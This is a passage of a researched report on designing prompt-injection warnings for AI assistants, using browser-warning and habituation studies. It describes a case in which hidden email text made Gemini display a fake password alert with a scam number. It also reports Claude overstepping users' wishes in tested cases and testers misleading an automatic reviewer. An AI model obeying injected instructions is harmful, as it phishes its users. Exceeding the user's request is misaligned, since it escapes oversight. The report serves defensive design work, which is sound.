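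| Dialog before an action | It delays legitimate actions too | Only the user knows whether they intended the action, and a mistake would do limited harm |

Internet Explorer's rule of interrupting only when the danger is confirmed can work for AI products if they also keep suspicious content out of the answer when the detector is unsure. With that protection, a passive banner is acceptable for uncertain cases. Internet Explorer did not have this protection and left the suspicious page open behind its pop-up, with the form ready to fill in.

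## Writing and laying out the message

A banner usually has no buttons, so it has to rely mostly on its words. The best evidence on how much wording affects behavior comes from Chrome's certificate warning, which users bypassed 70.2% of the time in 2013. Over the next two years, Google's researchers tested new pictures, wording and layouts. The layout had a large effect on what people did, but the wording had almost none.

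### Pictures and borrowed styling

Firefox users bypassed certificate warnings less than half as often as Chrome users, so Google first tested whether the look of Firefox's warning was the reason. Felt and colleagues (2014) showed small random groups of Chrome users one of seven versions of the warning and recorded how users responded to 130,754 warnings.

Three of the seven added a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light to Chrome's own warning. The pictures made little difference. Users bypassed the ordinary warning 67.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the policeman, 68.8% for the traffic light and 66.5% for the criminal. The researchers had hoped a face would make users more careful, because psychologists had found that people behave more considerately near a picture of watching eyes. The criminal's small advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers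 thought it might come from fear and not from the sense of being watched.

The copy of Firefox's warning did much better, at 56.1%. Removing its policeman made almost no difference (55.9%), and neither did redrawing the warning in Google's colors and button styles (55.8%). That left the text, the layout and the default button as possible causes. Firefox's warning avoided jargon, had a section headed "What Should I Do?" and made one choice clearly the default.

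Felt and colleagues estimated that the design of Firefox's warning, including its final dialog, explained between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The results suggest that a team designing an AI banner shouldn't spend long choosing between a shield and a padlock. An icon could still help people notice a small strip, which is easier to miss than a full-page warning.

### Simpler words, barely better understood

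Google then rewrote the warning. The old version used 77 words, including the title, to explain that the site had presented "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" by the computer. The new version had 22 words: the title "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information from the site, such as passwords, messages or credit cards. Google moved the technical explanation behind a link labeled "Advanced".

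In their 2015 paper, Felt and colleagues say they followed the standard advice to keep warnings simple, brief, specific and free of technical terms. One study they cite found that people are more likely to obey "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". They checked the text with SMOG, a formula that estimates the school grade needed to understand a passage. Chrome's old warning scored 11.0, and the new one scored 6.6, lower than the warnings in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari.

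They then tested whether people understood it, using 7,537 answers to one-question surveys that website visitors could complete to get past a paywall. The question appeared with a picture of a warning. The pictures used the same plain layout for all five browser texts, so only the words differed.

The first question was what might happen if you ignored the error while checking your email. The two options were that your computer might get malware or that a hacker might read your email. The second is correct, because a certificate warning is about someone intercepting the connection. The share of people who chose it was 37.7% with Chrome's old text and 49.2% with the new text.

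That is a real improvement, but a coin toss would have done as well. The older texts scored between 35.9% and 39.3%, which is worse than chance, so they seem to have pushed people toward the wrong answer. Many people apparently assume that any security message is about a virus.

Another question asked what information a hacker might see if the error appeared on Facebook or on Bank of America's website. The new text listed examples of data to help people infer that only data on that site was at risk. Most chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer and, for the bank, photos posted by friends. With the new text, only 12% gave the intended answer for Facebook and 18% for the bank. The choice of text made no significant difference.

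The third question was meant to test whether people could judge when a warning was likely to be false. A bank is less likely than a movie site to have a badly configured certificate, so a warning on a bank's site is more likely to be real. People rated an attack as more likely while paying bills online than while watching movies, whichever text they saw. Felt and colleagues found this encouraging, but people may have reasoned only that hackers are more interested in bank accounts, which requires no understanding of false alarms.

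People trying to get past a paywall have little reason to read carefully, but real Chrome users were also quick, deciding within 2.1 seconds for half of the certificate warnings they saw.

The researchers blamed the poor results partly on conflicting advice, since a text can't easily be both brief and specific. They chose brevity because people often skip long texts. They also cite an earlier study in which Biddle and colleagues did make Internet Explorer's certificate messages easier to understand, by removing technical language and explaining secrecy and identity separately. Injected instructions may be an easier subject than certificates, because most people can picture someone hiding a note for the AI in an email, but nobody seems to have tested this.

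### The layout that changed what people did

For their field experiment, Felt and colleagues used what they call *opinionated design*, which promotes the recommended choice through visual cues so that even someone who doesn't read the warning can tell what to do. In the new layout, the button for leaving the site was bright blue, the style Google uses for the main action elsewhere. The link for continuing was dark gray text and appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

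For a month in the summer of 2014, they randomly assigned some users of Chrome's pre-release versions to one of four warnings.

| Text | Layout | Adherence | Warnings recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Its effect may have been slightly larger, because a longer label made the button for continuing a little bigger in that version. Adding the new layout raised adherence by another 26 points.

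Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the old version's last month to 62%, and was still 61% around the end of the year. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized one, but this one covers more than 71 million warnings and its result is consistent with the experiment's. The lasting effect suggests that novelty wasn't the main cause.

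The layout changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the blue button and how much from hiding the link. Some people may have left only because they didn't realize they could continue. Felt and colleagues worried about this because they wanted to convince users, not trick them. They watched Chrome's help center for complaints and saw none from people who couldn't find the link. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who give up on a website rarely report it to the browser's maker.

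As in the 2013 study, the researchers couldn't tell which warnings were true. Opinionated design turns people away from harmless sites as well as dangerous ones.

### Why the layout doesn't help a banner

Opinionated design works by making one of two choices easier. Gemini's banner doesn't offer a choice, so a big blue "OK" button would only make users dismiss it sooner. Users make the risky decision, whether to open the attachment, later in the inbox, where the banner isn't visible.

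The Chrome experiment is also discouraging for banners because the blue button could protect people who didn't understand the warning, and a banner has no such safeguard. A banner therefore depends on comprehension, which Google's researchers failed to achieve even with a full page.

The banner can offer a choice if there is something useful to choose. When the product is confident that an email is an attack, the banner could have a prominent "Report phishing" button and a plain link to the message. Users would then decide what to do in the banner instead of the inbox, so its layout could influence their decision.

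Dialogs offer more scope for opinionated design. OpenAI's dialog about unverified links lets the user copy the link or open it, but has no cautious option. A prominent "Don't open" button would add one. Emphasizing "Cancel" in every confirmation would be a mistake, though. Most people who ask Gemini to delete three events want them deleted, and a layout that steers them away from their own request only gets in their way. A dialog should use opinionated design only when the product has a specific reason to suspect the action.

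### Color

Google had planned to make the certificate warning yellow, which would have signaled a lower risk than red. Researchers had found that people notice red warnings faster than black or green ones and obey them more often, but Google wanted to keep red for malware and phishing. Users often confused the three warnings, so if all three had been red, false certificate warnings could have made users trust the more accurate malware and phishing warnings less.

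But in the experiment, the yellow version did five points worse than the gray one. Felt and colleagues don't explain why. They had already noticed that vivid yellow and orange contrast poorly with both black and white text, so the page may have been harder to read. The blue button may also have stood out less.

This result is only weak evidence against Gemini's banner, which is also yellow. A full-page warning has the user's attention whatever its color, but a strip beside a summary has to attract it. On a white page, a yellow strip might gain more from being noticed than it loses in legibility. The team can avoid the contrast problem by putting black text on white or very pale yellow and using the strong color only for an edge or icon.

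Google's reason for reserving red is more useful to an AI team than the five-point difference. Gemini could use one color and title for links on the Safe Browsing list and another for text that its detector flags as suspicious, so that the detector's mistakes don't make users distrust warnings about listed links.

### Details behind a link

Gemini's banner and OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels both use "Learn more" links to explain the danger. Few people are likely to click them. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. In Firefox, nobody in the sample clicked "Technical Details", and 3% of the people who opened the final dialog clicked "View Certificate".

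If Gemini's users behaved the same way, only 16 of every 1,000 people who saw the banner would reach the explanation. That share could be higher for a banner, since readers aren't in the middle of a decision and may be curious, or lower, since they can ignore the banner entirely.

The two browsers also put their explanations in different places. Chrome named the fault in the main text, and users bypassed the warning much more often for some faults than for others. Firefox didn't name the fault until its final dialog, where people confirmed between 80% and 88% of exceptions for every common type of fault. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a detail can't influence a decision if users see it too late or not at all, and advised designers never to hide important details behind a link. The comparison isn't quite fair to Firefox, because people who reached the dialog had already clicked twice to get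 past the warning, but that is also a reason to put the detail earlier.

Gemini's hidden details include nearly everything a user could act on. The help article is still worth writing well, because even 1.6% of Gemini's users would be a large number of people. The article is a good place for background, such as how these attacks work and how to report a mistake, but the name of the email and the recommended action belong in the banner.

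### What people know about prompt injection

A notice could save space by calling the problem "prompt injection" if people knew what that meant, but no published survey appears to have asked them. The closest evidence is a German survey of more than 3,000 people by the federal cybersecurity office and a police crime prevention body. According to heise online's *AI fraud* (2026), only a minority knew that invisible instructions in a document can mislead an AI that summarizes it. Only 38% thought it realistic that someone could manipulate an AI agent into disclosing personal data.

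Those questions described the attack in plain words. Presumably even fewer people would recognize the technical term.

A larger group has heard of AI risks in general but associates them with fakes. In 2025, the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, and the company CybSafe polled more than 6,500 people in seven countries and reported that 65% used AI but most had no training in its risks. Nearly two thirds were concerned about AI-related crime, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. They worried particularly that AI would make impersonation easier and false information harder to spot. Someone with these fears might read a vague AI security notice as a warning that a machine wrote the email.

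Certificate warnings show how such misunderstandings can do harm. According to the 2015 paper, participants in earlier studies thought those warnings were about cookies, spyware or security updates. One participant dismissed the danger because "I use a Mac". That reasoning would make some sense for a virus, but it doesn't apply to someone intercepting the connection.

Gemini's other notice, "A security risk was identified and blocked", could lead to a similar mistake. A reader who thinks of viruses could conclude that Gemini has cleaned the email and made it safe to open. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, found that security warnings can make users trust a system more. The word "blocked" seems especially likely to do this, even though Gemini has only kept the email out of its own answer.

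The notice should therefore use everyday words to describe what happened. The term "prompt injection" can go in the help article, for people who need it to search for more information.

### Rewriting Gemini's notice

A useful notice tells the user what the product found, which message it was in, what the assistant did about it and what the user should do now. "Some content was excluded for security reasons" only partly explains what the assistant did and omits the other three.

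The warning doesn't name the email or recommend an action, and "security reasons" could mean a virus, a bad link or a company policy. "Excluded" describes what happened, but the warning leaves out who excluded the content and from what, so a nervous reader might wonder whether the email is still in the inbox.

This version covers all four points:

> Gemini left an email from Anna Berg out of this summary. Part of it looked like commands to the AI. You can read it, but don't open links or files you didn't expect.

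The notice is worded for a detector that is often wrong. "Looked like" is true even if the text turns out to be a quotation in a report about security. The notice doesn't accuse Anna Berg of anything, and following its advice causes little inconvenience if the email is harmless, because the user can still open a file they were waiting for. "Commands" is shorter than "instructions", and "orders" would confuse anyone who handles purchase orders.

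When the product has matched a known attack, it can be more direct:

> Gemini left an email from Hill Supplies out of this summary. The email contains text meant to trick the AI. Don't open its links or files. Report it as phishing.

SMOG was designed for samples of 30 sentences, so a better-suited check for a short notice is the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which also gives a school grade:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

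Gemini's notice has 7 words and 14 syllables in one sentence, so its grade is 2.73 + 23.6 − 15.59, or 10.7. The first rewrite has 33 words and 44 syllables in three sentences, so its grade is 4.4. The table also shows how long each notice takes to read at four words a second, an ordinary speed for adults.

| Notice | Words | Reading time | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's current text | 7 | 2 seconds | 10.7 |
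| Rewrite for an uncertain detection | 33 | 8 seconds | 4.4 |
| Rewrite for a known attack | 29 | 7 seconds | 3.5 |

These grades aren't comparable with the SMOG grades for the browser warnings, and they are easy to manipulate because the messages are so short. Changing "security reasons" to "safety reasons" would lower Gemini's grade from 10.7 to 7.4 without telling the user anything more. Chrome's new warning also had a low reading level, and people still did no better than chance on the question about who was attacking them. A low grade only shows that long words and long sentences won't keep people from understanding the message.

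The length is a more serious weakness. The first rewrite is 50% longer than Chrome's new warning, and people spend very little time on warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of Chrome users who bypassed a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. At four words a second, that is enough time to read about 6 and 14 words, respectively. A user who gives the banner three seconds will finish only the first sentence.

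For that reason, the first sentence names the sender and says that the email is missing from the summary. A reader who stops there knows that the summary is incomplete and where to look, which is more than Gemini's current text provides. On a phone, the product could show only that sentence and put the rest behind a tap, but many people would then never see the advice about links and files. For a known attack, it would be better to start with "Don't open the email from Hill Supplies" and explain afterward.

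A notice about several omitted emails would be even longer, so the product could give the number first ("Gemini left 3 emails out of this summary") and list the senders underneath. If the list regularly has ten names, the developers should fix the detector before they revise the wording.

### Whether to name the email

The main argument against naming the email is that some people will open it out of curiosity. The banner in the 2019 email experiment seems to have prompted people to look for the dangerous link, and they often clicked it anyway. A notice that names one email may have the same effect.

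Leaving out the name doesn't remove this risk, though. A user who learns that something is missing from a summary of thirty emails, and who must not miss anything, has to compare the summary with the inbox message by message. Eventually they will open the suspicious email without knowing which one it is. A user who doesn't check may still find it later in the day, with no information from the banner that could help.

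The notice should warn about links, attachments and requests for money or passwords, rather than about reading the email, because opening it is not the most dangerous step. This is why the rewrite for uncertain detections says "You can read it". In that version, the sender's name can also link to the message, since the detection is most likely a false alarm and the user may need the email. For a known attack, the product should name the email without linking to it.

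Honest wording may also stop fewer people. People who clicked past "This link might be dangerous!" in the 2025 experiment might have stopped at a blunter warning, and "Part of it looked like commands" is even milder. But if only a small share of flagged emails contain an attack, a notice that calls each one an attack will usually be false and may damage the sender's reputation. The team can use firmer words when its own data show that the detector is nearly always right.

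Specific details can also alarm people unnecessarily. Chrome's list of passwords, messages and credit cards didn't teach people which data was at risk, and most assumed that everything was. Someone who reads that an email contained commands to the AI may likewise fear that the assistant has already obeyed them and sent their files to a stranger. Microsoft's Defender deals with this by stating in its message to programmers that the blocked action did not run. An email assistant could add "Nothing was sent", but only if the product has checked a record of the assistant's actions. In a summary tool that can't send anything, those words would raise a worry that most readers didn't have.

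## Limiting repetition so that users keep paying attention

People who have seen a notice ten times are unlikely to read it carefully again, however well written it is. With the detectors measured so far, a heavy user could see two or three false notices a day, so the tenth might arrive within a week. Researchers have used brain scanners, participants' own phones and Chrome to study how people's response to repeated warnings declines. Makers of coding agents have since had the same problem with permission requests.

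### Habituation, fatigue and distrust

Three different processes can make people stop responding to warnings, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory that the brain forms a model of a new stimulus and compares later stimuli with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely. Habituation therefore depends on how often people see a warning and how similar it looks each time, and it can happen even if every warning is correct. It partly wears off when people don't see the warning for a while.

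*Warning fatigue*, in the narrow sense, is a declining willingness to act on repeated warnings, even though the user still notices them and may understand them. Any demand on the user's time can add to this fatigue, whatever it looks like, so changing a warning's color shouldn't help much.

Learned distrust comes from false alarms. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) quotes the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote in 1984 that "each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system." Someone who distrusts a warning may read every word and still not believe it. A few false alarms a year could be enough to cause distrust, though too few to cause much habituation.

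| Process | Cause | What the user does | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repeated warnings that look alike | Barely looks at the warning | Fewer warnings, longer gaps or a different look |
| Warning fatigue | Too many demands of any kind | Notices the warning but doesn't bother with it | Fewer demands, or less work for each one |
| Learned distrust | False alarms | Reads the warning and doesn't believe it | A more accurate detector |

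It is often hard to tell which process is at work. Krol and colleagues found in 2012 that 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings, which fits all three processes. Weinberger and Felt quote a participant in a different experiment who was clearer, saying that the phishing warning "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore." This person had noticed the warning but distrusted it because it resembled others.

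### Brain scans of people looking at warnings

Anderson, Vance and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in brain activity, to observe habituation directly. When people saw the same warnings repeatedly, activity in the visual areas of their brains fell sharply, and it fell less for repeated pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

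The group then tried *polymorphic* warnings, which look different each time they appear. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, one using fMRI and one tracking mouse movements, in which people habituated much less to polymorphic warnings than to conventional ones.

The decline can start very early. The 2015 paper's abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2015) in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, describes a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure. Weinberger and Felt also describe brain scans by Anderson and colleagues, and mention a decline after one exposure and a large drop after thirteen. A drop in visual processing is better evidence of habituation than of the effect of false alarms, which is how Weinberger and Felt present it, because people can look closely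 at a warning they don't believe.

In the larger 2018 study, Vance and colleagues followed 15 people for a working week. They spent about half an hour a day in the scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of any warning. Twenty of the warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 appeared as often, but with a different change each time: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

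Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number of stops by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and 0.20 for a varied one. Roughly half of the attention lost in a typical session returned overnight, but attention still declined over the week.

Over the whole week, attention, as measured by eye tracking, declined only about a fifth more slowly for the varied warnings, a smaller benefit than the paper's word "substantially" suggests. Attention to them also didn't recover better overnight, contrary to the paper's prediction.

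The participants were aged 19 to 29, lay in a scanner, had nothing at stake and saw far more warnings than anyone sees in ordinary life. Looking less at a familiar warning is a problem only if people then make worse decisions, because they don't need to reread something they already know.

### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

To test this, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps from a new category. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

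Most of the permissions were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were dangerous: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told participants never to install an app that requested any of these, and used a quiz to check that they knew the list. They also warned participants that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps could lose their course credit.

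The analysis covered 102 people, who each saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, or 71 in total. About a third of the warnings included a dangerous permission. For 55 participants, the warning always had the same design. For the other 47, the design changed with each warning. It came from a group of four, which was replaced every four days with another four from a set of 16.

Both groups started by refusing 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, the group with the unchanging design refused 55%, and the group with the varied design refused 76%. In the study's statistical model, the odds that a person would refuse halved about every 26 warnings with the unchanging design and about every 58 with the varied one.

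This is the best evidence that habituation changes what people do. The two groups saw the same kinds of permissions, and their warnings were harmless equally often, so distrust can't easily explain the 21-point difference. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline. Some of that benefit may have come from the designs themselves, since a red or moving warning can seem more serious as well as newer.

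The varied group still got worse by 11 points. These participants may have tired of the task, or noticed that nothing bad happened after they installed a dangerous app. Changing the warning's appearance wouldn't solve either problem.

At 2.7 false notices a day, an assistant's user would see 71 in less than four weeks. But the figures don't apply directly to banners, because the students had to respond to every warning, while a user can ignore a banner from the first day. Attention to a banner could therefore start lower and have less room to fall.

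### When only the text changes

Two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarize, suggest that naming the sender in a notice, so that its text differs each time, is not enough to keep people reading. In the first, published in 2013, people on Mechanical Turk saw a dialog many times in quick succession, and then its message changed. Only 14% recognized the change immediately.

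That result alone can't show how much repetition contributed, because people might have missed the change anyway. The second experiment, in 2014, therefore tested the dialog at four frequencies. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately recognized the change to about a third.

People in these experiments dismissed dialogs much faster than people would in normal use. Still, a user who sees "Gemini left an email from … out of this summary" every morning could easily overlook the sender's name on the one morning when it matters.

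Forcing people to interact with the changing part should help, as it did in the 2019 email experiment. But each participant saw only three phishing emails, so the experiment didn't test whether the technique still works after dozens of repetitions.

### Attention lost to other notifications

Users may already be habituated to security banners when they see their first one. An analysis of 40,191 Android users, cited by Vance and colleagues, found that people received nearly 26 notifications a day. Few of those would have been security warnings, but people learn to dismiss both in much the same way.

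*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation to ordinary notifications spreads to security warnings. In an online experiment, people saw a frequent notification that had nothing to do with security, and then a single security warning. Their habituation to the notification carried over, so they paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to obey it.

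The effect depended on how similar the two messages looked and felt. This helps to distinguish habituation from fatigue, because someone who was just tired of messages would presumably ignore a different-looking warning too. The researchers concluded that the cause was habituation spreading from one message to the other, not fatigue.

A longer paper with almost the same title, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), added two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. It reports that designers can reduce the spread of habituation by making security warnings look different from notifications or require a different response. It also reports that habituation can spread even when people consciously know the difference between a warning and a notification. A product team therefore can't rule out the problem by asking users whether they can tell the two apart.

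If an assistant uses the same yellow strip for new features, storage limits and detected attacks, users will give the attack notice only as much attention as they still give the other two. The security team may not know how often other teams use the strip, so it should count every message in that style, not just its own.

### Chrome's most common certificate error

Akhawe and Felt used field data from Chrome to compare how often users saw each of the three most common certificate errors in 2013, how often they bypassed each one, and how quickly they did so. The data show a pattern that repetition could explain.

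| Error | Share of certificate warnings | Click-through rate | Time within which users bypassed about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People bypassed warnings faster and more often when the error was more common. Akhawe and Felt called this "consistent with" warning fatigue in the broad sense, and recommended that designers limit the number of warnings.

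Their caution was justified, because the errors differ in more than frequency. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked normally the week before, so the warning surprises regular visitors. A site whose certificate has an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it. They may have considered the risk properly the first time and have no reason to do so again.

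The errors might also occur on different kinds of site. Akhawe and Felt doubted that unknown-issuer errors were more common on unimportant sites, because the type of error made little difference to what users did in Firefox's final dialog. That is weak evidence, since people who reached the dialog had already decided to continue.

With only three types of error, almost any other difference between them could produce the same ranking. The data also combine warnings from millions of users without showing how many each person had seen before. Randomly giving some users more warnings than others and comparing how they respond to the next one would provide stronger evidence.

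### Remembering a decision

Google later changed how often Chrome repeated its certificate warnings. Before that, Chrome stored a user's decision to bypass a warning only until the browser restarted, a rule its engineers had chosen because it was easy to program. The average browser session lasted slightly less than a day, so someone who relied on a badly configured site could see the same false alarm every morning.

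Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six rules for how long the browser should remember a user's decision to bypass a warning. They ran the experiment for three months so that even the longest of these exceptions could expire, then recorded about 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. They measured adherence and what they called *regret*, which is how often people who had bypassed a warning heeded it when it reappeared.

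| How long Chrome remembered | Adherence | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Adherence rose by 19 points between the shortest and longest periods. Weinberger and Felt note that this is nearly as much as Google gained from completely redesigning the warning.

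Much of the increase could come simply from repeated bypasses dropping out of the count, though. Users bypassed about 77 warnings for every 100 they heeded under the original rule, and 43 under the one-week rule. Removing 34 repeated bypasses would produce the entire increase from 56% to 70%, even if nobody paid any more attention to the remaining warnings.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that remembering users' decisions spares them useless interruptions. It is much weaker evidence that users take the remaining warnings more seriously, which Weinberger and Felt only hoped would happen over time.

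However, Chrome also saves mistaken decisions, so someone who bypasses a warning about a real attack stays exposed until the exception expires. Google decided to accept an increase in regret of no more than five percentage points, which ruled out the two longest periods, and chose one week. After the change reached all users in September 2015, adherence was 72% and regret was 18%.

Chrome also stored the faulty certificate's fingerprint along with the site's name, so the exception didn't cover a different faulty certificate. It deleted the exception as soon as the site presented a valid certificate, since the user might have bypassed the earlier warning on an unsafe network.

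Users are unlikely to notice the details of such a rule. In surveys several months later, about half of the people who answered on their way to a website said they didn't know how long Chrome remembered their decision. In a separate group asked how long they would like it to last, half preferred to be asked again in each session. A product team can set the period according to the risk without worrying much about surprising people, but it should provide an easy way to undo a decision, such as the button Google added.

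### Permission requests from coding agents

Repetition is now a problem with AI agents too. A coding agent that requests approval for each command can interrupt a programmer dozens of times in one session, mostly for harmless commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users may not have become less careful, because the two figures may cover different users and commands. For example, some users had switched to automatic checking in the meantime.

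The 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that people approve without reading. OpenAI's AI reviewer for its Codex agent approves about 99% of the requests it checks, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. That figure may be a little high because it includes some requests that users had already approved. Still, a careful human might approve nearly as many, so an approval rate can't measure attention unless we know how many of the requests deserved a refusal.

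Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative because every tester saw one command that deserved a refusal. Refusals fell as sessions went on. Repetition is the obvious explanation, but testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The results from early in the sessions are more worrying, because about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even before the requests had piled up. Showing fewer requests might prevent the later fall, but it wouldn't explain the danger to people who missed it at the start. Some of them may have become used to similar requests in earlier work.

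Users also avoid permission prompts on their own. As of June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules approved any code run in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behavior among OpenAI's staff, including a sizable minority who allowed every command beginning with "python".

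A strong argument against relying on frequent approval requests is that people may turn them off. Someone who does so no longer sees any requests, which is riskier than approving one dangerous command by mistake.

### How the makers responded

Both companies reduced the number of permission requests. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a *sandbox*, an area where the agent can work without asking permission but can't change files outside a chosen folder or contact unapproved servers. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission requests by 84%.

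The next step was to let software answer the remaining requests. Anthropic launched its automatic check in March 2026, and OpenAI released its reviewer in April. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so the user had to decide on three actions instead of 720.

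Automatic checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that relying on the check could be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every command. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its automatic reviewer. But automatic checks aren't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's later experiment the check's performance stayed level however long the session lasted.

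Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. It also reports that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. This suggests that automatic approval isn't always careless. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the overall direction, which is a reasonable way to supervise if they know what to look for.

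Most users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can't judge a shell command however attentive they are, so Anthropic put the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects. Users of an email assistant have similar trouble judging injected instructions. Limiting what the assistant can do protects them even if they never read a warning.

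### Reducing the number of notices

The first thing to adjust is the detector's threshold for showing a notice. A higher threshold reduces habituation, fatigue and distrust at once, but the detector misses more attacks. Anthropic's check for Claude Code shows a similar trade-off. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that the system missed from 6.6% to 17%.

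The detector can use a lower threshold for measures that don't involve the user. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic's system warns the model about suspicious content without telling the programmer. An email assistant could do the same with slightly suspicious messages and still include them in the summary, so that it notifies the user only when it leaves something out. However, if one of those messages does contain an injection, the user's protection depends on the model resisting it.

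Grouping also reduces the number of warnings. If the assistant leaves out three emails, reporting them in one line interrupts the reader once instead of three times. The best available evidence for grouping is indirect. Claude Code users rejected plans for whole tasks far more often than individual requests, which may mean that they think harder about one large decision than about many small ones.

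A grouped notice can hide the one item that matters, and users will soon stop noticing a line that appears in every morning's summary, too. The product should therefore group only uncertain detections. An email that matches a known attack needs its own immediate notice, because a daily digest might arrive after the user has opened the attachment.

Remembering a user's decision works well for recurring false alarms. Suppose a security engineer subscribes to a weekly newsletter that quotes injected instructions, and the assistant leaves out every issue. After the engineer restores one issue, the product could stop flagging the newsletter.

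The hard part is deciding exactly what to remember when a reader restores a newsletter. Like Chrome, the product could store a fingerprint of the particular message, which is safe but wouldn't cover next week's issue. Trusting the sender would cover later issues, but an attacker who took over the newsletter's account could then reach every reader who had restored it. A reasonable compromise is to trust the sender for summaries, let that trust expire, and keep blocking known attacks and risky actions from any sender. The broad rules that programmers wrote for themselves are a good reason not to make "always allow" the easiest option.

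### Keeping the remaining notices noticeable

Reserving a distinct visual style for serious warnings protects users' attention as well as their trust, because they don't get used to the style by seeing it on everyday messages. The notice "Left out of this summary" could be a plain gray line, and the yellow banner could appear only for known attacks and links on the Safe Browsing list.

Some users will take the gray line to mean that the email is harmless, and a few of those emails will be real attacks. This risk is acceptable if most uncertain detections are false. Keeping the banner rare is harder, because every team in a company has a message it considers important. One person should have to approve each new use of the banner style.

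Varying the banner's appearance has the best experimental support of any remedy for habituation, but it is a poor choice when the detector is usually wrong. Users would read more of the false alarms, which would take more of their time and give them more reason to distrust the next banner. They would also find it harder to learn what a genuine banner looks like, which would help anyone trying to fake one.

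Variation makes more sense in the rare dialogs that appear before a risky action. In a 2007 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarize, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón randomly changed the position of a warning's buttons, and users ignored the message less often in risky situations. People who click out of habit will sometimes press the wrong button, so the product should move the buttons only where a mistaken click would cancel the action or be easy to undo.

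## Keeping attackers from imitating or misusing the banner

AI assistants show security messages in or beside their answers, and anyone who can get text into an email or web page may be able to influence those answers. An attacker can make the assistant display a false security alert, or set off the detector on purpose so that the product leaves out a genuine message or refuses to answer.

### False alerts in an assistant's answer

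In Figueroa's July 2025 demonstration, hidden text in an email posed as an administrator's instruction and made Gemini show the user a false password alert with a number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so spam filters had little to catch. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reported that its writer could also add phishing links to the alert.

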